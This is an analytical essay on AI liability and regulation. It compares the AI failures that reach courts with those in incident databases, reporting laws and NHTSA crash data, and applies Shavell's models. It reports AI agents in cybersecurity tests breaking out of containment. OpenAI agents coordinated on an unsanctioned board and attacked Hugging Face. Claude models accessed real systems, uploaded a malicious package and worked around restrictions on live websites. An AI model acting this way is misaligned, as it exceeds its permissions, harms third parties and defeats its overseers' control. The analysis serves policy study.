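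The first two filters are also the first two steps towards a lawsuit. An American chatbot that produces something shocking is very likely to get into the database. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is less likely to. If its operator replaces it before anyone identifies the pattern, neither the database nor a court will record the failure.

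The database's contributors introduce further biases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 of its incidents and found that the reports came almost entirely from English-language media. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. That number may partly reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

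Lawsuits also generate news coverage, which helps incidents get into the database. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the reported responses to 1,127 incidents in it. They found court or police action, including criminal cases, in 253 (22%), and they warn that news coverage favours legal responses over quiet technical fixes. Even so, the share is far higher than in medicine, where only about 2% of negligent hospital injuries led to a claim. The database probably contains mostly failures that had already attracted attention, since it is hard to believe that AI failures are so much more likely than medical ones to end up in court.

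Because of this overlap, the database probably looks more like the courts' caseload than the full range of failures does. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the gap for subjects journalists like, such as deepfake scams, and greatly understate how many obscure failures the courts miss.

Counting incidents also leaves out their size. An entry can describe one collision or a pattern affecting thousands of people, so the comparison cannot show whether the most harmful failures reach the courts.

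Mengesha and colleagues show how large the undercount can be. They estimated that in 2025, about 4 million of American users' conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The database had 12 matching entries for that year, only six of which described individual people. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots and counts poor replies, most of which presumably injured nobody.

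The trend was just as misleading, because it suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while conversations about suicide and self-harm tripled to about 12 million and the estimated share with a poor reply fell from 60% to about a third. A court applying the Hand formula needs that share to judge the risk, and cannot get it from the number of news reports or lawsuits.

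### Checks against other collections

The dominance of intellectual property seems partly peculiar to American federal courts. Assunção's *Beyond regulation* describes a broader collection, AI on Trial, with 500 decisions by courts and administrative bodies in 39 jurisdictions. Only 56, or 11%, concern intellectual property. The largest category is again the legal profession's own use of AI, with 92 cases, and it grew from three cases in 2021 to 32 in 2024. Another 49 cases concern governments' use of AI in areas such as immigration and benefits. Judges across jurisdictions seem to deal readily with AI mistakes made in cases before them.

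Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, sorted American lawsuits and reported harms in healthcare by the same list of doctors' tasks, which avoided the problem of mismatched categories. Of 12 entries in two litigation trackers, 11 concerned treatment decisions and none concerned diagnosis. Nearly all of the 11 involved a health insurer using AI to refuse payment or a state using it to cut benefits. Of 19 reported harms from a separate database, 12 concerned treatment decisions and four concerned diagnosis.

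The difference is plausible because a refused claim produces a letter, a known decision-maker and a measurable loss, and the same policy affects enough people for a class action. But a patient whose doctor received bad advice from a diagnostic tool may never learn that the tool existed. Mansi and Riedl also found that hospitals and developers often withdrew systems that performed badly after doctors complained, which removes a reason to sue.

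But there are only 31 entries, and two of the 12 lawsuit entries are duplicates. If the entries were shuffled at random, all four diagnosis entries would land among the reported harms about 12% of the time. The study supports the idea that courts see some kinds of AI failure more than others, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some AI failures from 2026 are well documented because developers and outside investigators described them publicly. For each one, we can ask whether anyone would have sued.

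In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days. Two of the investigators worked for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. An injured person would normally need discovery to get comparable evidence.

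The most obvious victim was Hugging Face, whose most obvious loss was the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. KQED reported that the company detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. That probably reduced its losses, and so the value of any lawsuit. A victim's good defences can therefore make a careless developer less likely to end up in court, even though the developer took no more care.

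The legal claims would also be complicated. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but it is aimed at people who break in knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, though not to leave the test environment or attack another company. No court has settled whether an agent's purpose counts as its developer's. Negligence fits the facts better, but it rarely covers purely financial losses like these. Hugging Face's users would have a claim only if they could show that the intrusion harmed them.

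### Intrusions that the victims might never have noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. In September Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

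By then it had found a fourth case. Its first search of 141,000 transcripts missed that case, and a broader search of 481 million found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The September assessment did not cover a further incident that British government testers had reported.

The affected organisations could seek the cost of checking and repairing their systems. In another of the incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so anyone who installed it might also have had a claim. But potential plaintiffs have to know what happened, and here much of that information came from Anthropic, the potential defendant. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected. If Anthropic had stopped after its first search, one victim might have been unable to trace the intrusion to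 an AI system.

The Next Web adds that the same outside partner had built all four tests. A plaintiff would have to work out whether the developer or the partner was responsible for the misconfiguration, and each would have reason to blame the other. That uncertainty would make a small claim hard to justify. Developers commonly use outside evaluators to test AI, so a ruling on how much checking they owe when they do would be useful to the whole industry.

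Anthropic's report of 9 October described less dramatic failures. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam.

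A plaintiff is hard to identify for most of these failures. The police lost a little staff time. Someone falsely accused in a tip might have a defamation claim if officers acted on it, but none did here. Yet a system that works around restrictions on live websites could do serious damage in other circumstances, and much the same precautions would probably prevent it. These failures are therefore important for what they reveal about missing precautions, even though they would yield almost nothing in damages.

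### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state brought the case, rather than an injured person, which makes it the best counterexample to the claim that courts will hear only about failures with a badly hurt victim and a large loss.

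On 4 August, a coalition of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also argued that the company's inability to control its products might pose an imminent risk of irreparable harm. Alabama later opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe had violated state consumer law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

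California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on reporting by POLITICO, mentions an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A private plaintiff would not have negotiated such terms in advance.

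Public prosecutors can also bring claims that private plaintiffs cannot. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general can seek penalties and court orders without identifying anyone who lost anything.

In the earlier illustration, a failure with a 40% chance of passing each of seven steps led to an opinion 0.16% of the time. If a prosecutor made it certain that a lawyer would take the case and that someone would file suit, the figure would rise to about 1%, roughly six times as high. The failure would still have to come to light, and the suit would have to avoid both dismissal and settlement.

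Hugging Face noticed this break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and elected officials have reason to pick ones that voters have heard of, such as a large attack by a famous company's agents. No state appears to have sued Anthropic over the intrusions during its tests, which raised similar questions of containment on a smaller scale. Public suits may therefore broaden the kinds of harm that courts consider while still concentrating on the most visible events.

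California's allegations are closer to negligence than the claims in many consumer-protection suits. They raise the questions a court would ask about reasonable care: whether an attack was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were adequate. If a court answered them in writing, other developers could learn a good deal about isolating and monitoring agents during tests. But the outcome may depend on what OpenAI told the public or promised the state, or the case may settle before a judge weighs the cost of the missing precautions against the risk.

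### Near misses

Negligence law normally compensates people for harm, not for risk. Yu and Hutson point out that a near miss is therefore unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, even if it clearly exposed a missing precaution.

Suppose a careless practice leads to 50 dangerous events a year, each with a 1% chance of serious injury. The chance that a year will pass without an injury, and so without a plaintiff, is 61%. Someone who saw all 50 events could identify the problem within weeks. A court would probably wait more than a year for its first case, and years more for an opinion.

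Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files, but the Court held that the risk of someone seeing it was not a concrete enough injury. If an AI system wrote false statements into thousands of records, federal courts could likewise limit damages to the people whose false records someone had used.

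Near misses still influence court-made law if they come out in a later case. A plaintiff who obtains a developer's incident log can use earlier events to argue that her injury was foreseeable. This use of the log comes too late to prevent the first injury, and it gives developers a reason to be careful about what they record.

### Diffuse harm and absent defendants

Class actions are the main way to sue over many small losses. Yu and Hutson found 37 opinions in AI class actions, 25 of them involving consumer-protection statutes and only nine involving tort claims. Some statutes make such suits worthwhile by fixing the damages in advance. An Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, lets people sue over misuse without proving their losses, and it comes up repeatedly in the federal opinions.

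This shows that legislatures can bring diffuse harm into court. It also explains why the resulting cases focus on narrow questions. Illinois courts ask whether a company obtained consent before collecting someone's facial measurements. They don't need to ask whether the facial recognition system was accurate enough to use, which may matter more to someone it misidentifies.

States can also sue over harm to the public as a whole. The Florida Attorney General has asked a court to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. The state doesn't have to trace each person's loss under this doctrine, so it could cover claims such as damage to children's thinking skills. But courts disagree about whether the doctrine applies to products. Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it in 2021, when it overturned a judgment against an opioid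 manufacturer.

Victims cannot sue someone nobody can identify. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the user of the system was known in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. Victims may still sue the platform that spread the material or a company whose software produced it. Courts would then decide how carefully those companies must act, but would not rule on the conduct of the anonymous person who caused the harm.

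### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Liability encourages precautions by making the developer pay for the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for the rare disasters that count most when failures are weighted by expected harm.

A hypothetical developer worth $10 billion could spend $50 million on better containment and remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The precaution would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, and a 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of only $10 million. If it considers only its expected payments, it will skip the precaution, even if a court has stated the standard of care perfectly.

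Timing makes this worse, because the first lawsuit over a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it, and the developer might go bankrupt before any judge heard the evidence. Rulings on repeated smaller accidents eventually show which precautions courts consider reasonable, but a large enough disaster may be the first of its size.

Smaller failures could supply some of the missing guidance if they have the same causes as larger ones. A ruling on how OpenAI isolated its agents before the July break-in might apply equally to agents capable of much more damage. It would be less useful against dangers that don't cause minor accidents first, such as a capability that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

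## Which failures regulators act on

Courts see an unrepresentative sample of AI failures, but this counts against court-made standards only if someone else sees a better one. Regulators are the obvious candidates because they can write rules without waiting for an injured person to sue. They still need a source of information about failures, however, and a notorious event can influence a regulator as easily as a judge.

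### Rules that follow famous cases

In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) extend Schauer's argument about judges to anyone who writes general rules. Their example is a ban on phone calls while driving. A sensible policymaker would ask how many drivers make calls, how many accidents result, and how hands-free devices will change both numbers, and could not learn any of this from one terrible crash.

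Courts have no investigators to carry out such a survey. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that each stage of litigation tends to select unusual cases. In their example, a tobacco company settles two dozen claims, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the smoker had ignored especially obvious warnings. The appeal court then bases its rule for all smokers on that case.

Jury verdicts set no precedent, but they can distort behaviour much as precedents do. Restaurant owners heard about the verdict against McDonald's over a hot coffee spill, but they probably did not hear about the coffee suits that judges dismissed or think about the billions of cups served without injury.

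More precedents may not help much. Schauer and Zeckhauser simulated disputes in which precedent could settle a new case in two ways. The defendant lost if the facts were at least as bad for it, on every relevant factor, as in a case a defendant had already lost, and won if they were at least as good on every factor as in a case a defendant had won. After 100 decisions, precedent left fewer than 2% of new disputes open when one factor mattered, over 20% when two did, and almost half when three did. With ten factors, it settled none of the 1,000 disputes they tried. Whether an AI developer took reasonable care could easily depend on ten factors.

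But legislatures and agencies often start from single cases too. Committees invite victims to testify, and politicians choose sympathetic examples for their speeches. Public outrage may even lead a legislator to vote for a law they suspect is misdirected. The resulting rule will almost certainly deal with the kind of event that prompted it, however rare.

The Brady Law, a federal gun control act of 1993, is one of their examples. In 1981, John Hinckley shot President Reagan and his press secretary, James Brady, with a revolver he had bought at a Dallas pawnshop. The law made licensed dealers wait for a background check before selling a handgun, but it did not require private sellers to check buyers. An attempt to assassinate a president is not typical gun violence, and surveys of American prisoners have found that most of those who had guns got them from friends, relatives or street sellers.

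Ludwig and Cook (2000) compared 32 states where the law imposed new checks with 18 that already had similar ones. They found no significant difference in adult homicide rates afterwards, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. This doesn't prove that the shooting distorted the law. Congress may have exempted private sales because wider checks would not have passed.

Something similar could happen with AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar called for regular independent safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Both measures would apply to many other failures, so the break-in may have been a good prompt for proposing them. A law that dealt only with agents escaping from cybersecurity tests would be a clearer case of the problem.

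Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a court must work from a particular dispute, whereas a regulator does so only some of the time. They do not conclude that regulation is better than litigation. As they admit, their evidence consists of selected examples, so it cannot show how often regulators do better.

### What a regulator can ask for

A regulator can require companies to report failures that injured nobody. The American aviation system has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976, and few of those events could have led to a lawsuit. A regulator can also ask every company the same question, which would have helped the judge in the Hadfield example who saw only developers with unusually high testing costs. And it can ask how often people use a product without trouble, which is needed to estimate the probability of injury in the Hand formula.

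A reporting duty avoids several of the steps at which potential lawsuits drop out. The victim doesn't have to trace the harm to an AI system, find a lawyer or refuse a settlement. The developer has to detect the failure, decide that it meets the reporting threshold, and report it. If failures had a 60% chance of passing each step, about 22% would reach the regulator through these three steps, while 2.8% would pass the seven steps to a court opinion. However, the developer controls all three reporting steps, and failures below the threshold need not be reported.

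### Reporting duties for frontier models

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some failures. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state amended it in March 2026 to resemble California's law, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines.

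| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
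| How soon | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
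| Publication | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2028 | No general duty to publish incident reports |

The four kinds of incident in the American laws are narrow:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
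- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that contributes to one user's suicide would rarely meet this definition, though it may well lead to a lawsuit. In California and New York, the failures that regulators act on barely overlap with those that reach the courts.

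The testing duties also differ. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The American laws prescribe no particular test. They require developers with more than about $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, unless they arrange another schedule.

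This last duty gives officials information that no plaintiff would normally have, because it covers models that the public has never used. But California exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from its public records law, and New York has a similar exemption, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. Judges and other developers will learn about the incidents only from the annual summaries, which leave out the developers' names. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A plaintiff could still ask a developer for the underlying facts in discovery, but only after learning enough to sue.

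Enforcement is hard to observe too. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and its law also gives injured people no right to sue over a breach.

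### Federal access before release

The federal arrangement goes further and is more secretive. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then find a dangerous capability before it hurt anyone, which courts can almost never do.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

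The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which failures officials look for or how much risk they accept. A developer whose release the government delays presumably learns something about the standard, but its competitors learn about as much as they would from a confidential settlement. A court opinion, by contrast, gives reasons that everyone can read, even if the case is unrepresentative.

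Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

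The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would do the most to change what regulators see. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would depend less on what developers choose to report. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position might then recover losses that negligence law rarely covers, so courts would probably hear about a wider range of failures. But if the final text made developers liable however careful they had been, judges would not need to decide which precautions amount to reasonable care.

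### Car crashes in two samples

Driver assistance is one of the few technologies for which both samples already exist. These systems steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a standing order requiring companies to report any crash in which such a system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds, if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA publishes the reports, though companies can keep some details confidential.

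Its first summary, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla reported 273 of them and Honda 90. The reports recorded six deaths and five serious injuries, although many did not give the severity of any injuries. Most of these crashes would probably never have led to a lawsuit against the carmaker.

The lawsuits that reach trial look very different. The best known, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

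In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot's design was defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It put two-thirds of the blame on McGee and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Before this verdict, Tesla had won two jury trials in California over Autopilot crashes and settled a third case, over the death of an Apple engineer, just before trial. It had also rejected an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million. In September 2025 it settled two more California suits over fatal crashes. These cases are too few to test the settlement models, but they show how few of the crashes in the regulator's sample reach a jury. The *Benavides* crash is not in the standing order's data because it happened two years before the order.

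| | Reports to NHTSA | Lawsuits that reach trial |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a crash in | The system was in use and the crash met a reporting threshold | The victims found a lawyer, and the case survived dismissal and did not settle |
| Typical harm | Anything from a damaged car to a death | A death or life-changing injury |
| Detail on each crash | A standard form, sometimes with a censored narrative | Company documents, expert analysis and testimony |
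| What is missing | Crashes the company did not know about, and the miles driven safely | Minor crashes, and most of those that settled |

The two samples still pointed to some of the same problems. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because of 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped, which were as unusual and vivid as Schauer and Zeckhauser's examples. It later widened the inquiry and reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or too little data.

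Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften. In another 111, drivers accidentally switched off part of the system and left the road, and 145 happened on slippery surfaces. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those controls.

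The *Benavides* jury heard about one crash in detail and blamed a design that NHTSA had already criticised after studying hundreds. This is reassuring about the verdict, because the crash closely resembles those in the largest group. The verdict is much less informative about the other two groups, which made up 55% of the total. NHTSA's inquiry also shows that an agency can start from a few striking events without reaching a narrow result, if it can then ask for the rest of the data.

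### Missing crashes and missing miles

NHTSA's sample also has serious gaps, because a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers learn of crashes mostly from customers' complaints or claims. NHTSA warned in its first summary that these differences made comparisons between companies unreliable.

Even Tesla does not learn of many crashes involving its cars. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it noted that the company received data mainly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage could also stop a car from sending data.

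The reports do not include how far cars drove with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Suppose two makers' systems each have 100 crashes, the first over 500 million miles and the second over 100 million. If the first maker learns of and reports 90 of its crashes and the second only 10, the first system will look nine times as dangerous, although it crashes one-fifth as often per mile.

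Some crash reports also reach regulators late or incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. In 2024 the driverless-taxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after filing reports that didn't mention that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed a tow. A fall in reported crashes after that date could therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer cars.

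Lawsuits can uncover what these reports miss. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, *The Washington Post* reported. A regulator that handles hundreds of reports can rarely put that much effort into one of them.

### Failures below the threshold

Reporting thresholds matter even more for frontier models than for cars, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The break-in caused no known death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories in California's law did not apply. The fourth might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk.

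An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. But LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois required a report. Illinois is the third state to enact reporting duties for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

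The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. A regulator that relies on such disclosures sees the same sample of failures as everyone else, and a developer with a worse record may disclose less. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Its proposals included a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Such a duty would help with similar failures, but it would also be a rule prompted by one famous case.

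European law has a lower threshold but a different gap. The code of practice covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. The AI Act, however, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation by accident does not obviously fit that definition.

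The Commission has begun to test these limits. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents after the summer's break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. An injured person could probably get similar information only by filing a suit that survived a motion to dismiss.

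On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this, because both companies were running tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand better precautions for models on the market but might have no power over the experiments in which these failures occurred.

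## Comparing liability with regulation for frontier models

Regulators can learn about failures that never reach a court, but they may act late or write rules that fit most developers badly. Shavell (1983) argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought society had mostly chosen well by leaving ordinary accidents to tort law and regulating hazards to health and the environment. Frontier models pose both kinds of risk.

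### How missing lawsuits weaken liability

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the first three criteria mathematically. An injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the injurer's spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm an accident would cause. The chance that a lawsuit follows is q, and y is everything the injurer owns. Society wants the injurer to minimise x + p(x)h instead, and the two objectives match only if victims always sue and the injurer can always pay. A regulator avoids both problems by requiring care in advance. In the model, however, the regulator knows how potential harm varies across injurers but not how much any particular injurer might cause, so it must set one standard for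 all of them.

In an example with invented figures, two AI developers could each pay for any harm they caused. Without precautions, the safer one would cause expected harm of $4 million and the riskier one $196 million. Spending $x million on precautions divides either developer's expected harm by 1 + x.

| | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
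| Ideal | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| Regulation, with one standard for both | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Liability, if 25% of injuries lead to a suit | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| Liability at 25%, plus a minimum standard of 1 | 1 | 6 | 37 |
| Liability, if 2% of injuries lead to a suit | 0 | 1 | 104 |

Liability and regulation cost the same here when a quarter of injuries lead to a suit. Above that share, liability costs less because each developer adjusts its spending to its own risk. Combining the two costs even less, and the regulatory standard can then be much lower, since liability already pushes the riskier developer beyond it. The last row uses roughly the share of negligent hospital injuries that led to a claim. At that rate, liability hardly affects either developer, and adding it to regulation has no benefit.

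Unrepresentative litigation affects this model through q. If victims sue in half the cases of one kind of failure and 1% of the cases of another, a developer has good reason to guard against the first and neglect the second, even if both do equal harm.

When some harms never lead to a suit, this can also distort the standard of care that courts set, an effect Shavell's model leaves out. Shavell assumes strict liability, under which an injurer who loses a suit pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, a court must also decide how much care was enough, based on the disputes that reach it. Strict liability would remove the distortion by sparing courts that decision, but developers would still have little reason to prevent harms that nobody sues over.

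### The four criteria applied to AI

One argument for liability is that a developer understands its own models far better than any official does. But officials may have information the developer lacks, such as intelligence about groups trying to make biological weapons or reports of failures at competing companies. An extension of Shavell's model covers this kind of situation, where only the injurer knows one part of the potential harm and only the regulator knows another.

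A court in a negligence case starts with neither kind of knowledge and depends on the parties' experts. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to study models. People with modest claims could drop out at this stage too.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation to liability for the largest risks. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose system might cause $200 billion in damage, and gives the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table are derived from his figures.

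| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, since a careful developer may escape liability altogether.

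On his own figures, that depends on which programme the court requires. If the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer adopts it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court correctly requires the comprehensive programme, compliance costs $200 million, so the developer keeps the basic one and risks bankruptcy. A court that set the standard too low would therefore get more safety than one that applied the Hand formula correctly. A regulator that could check compliance before release would not face this problem.

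Ramakrishnan adds that liability could even encourage recklessness. A developer that already expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a new product that could earn enough to save the company.

AI companies are likely to escape lawsuits over many AI harms. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was.

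Developers can also influence this chance. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty rewards the company for releasing the model in the way that is easier to misuse. Defendants therefore partly determine which failures reach court, and a court that sees few suits over openly released models cannot infer that those models are safe.

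Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that courts examine a defendant's care only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator usually must check compliance whether or not harm occurs. If one release in a hundred injures someone, a regulator inspects a hundred releases for each one that a court would examine.

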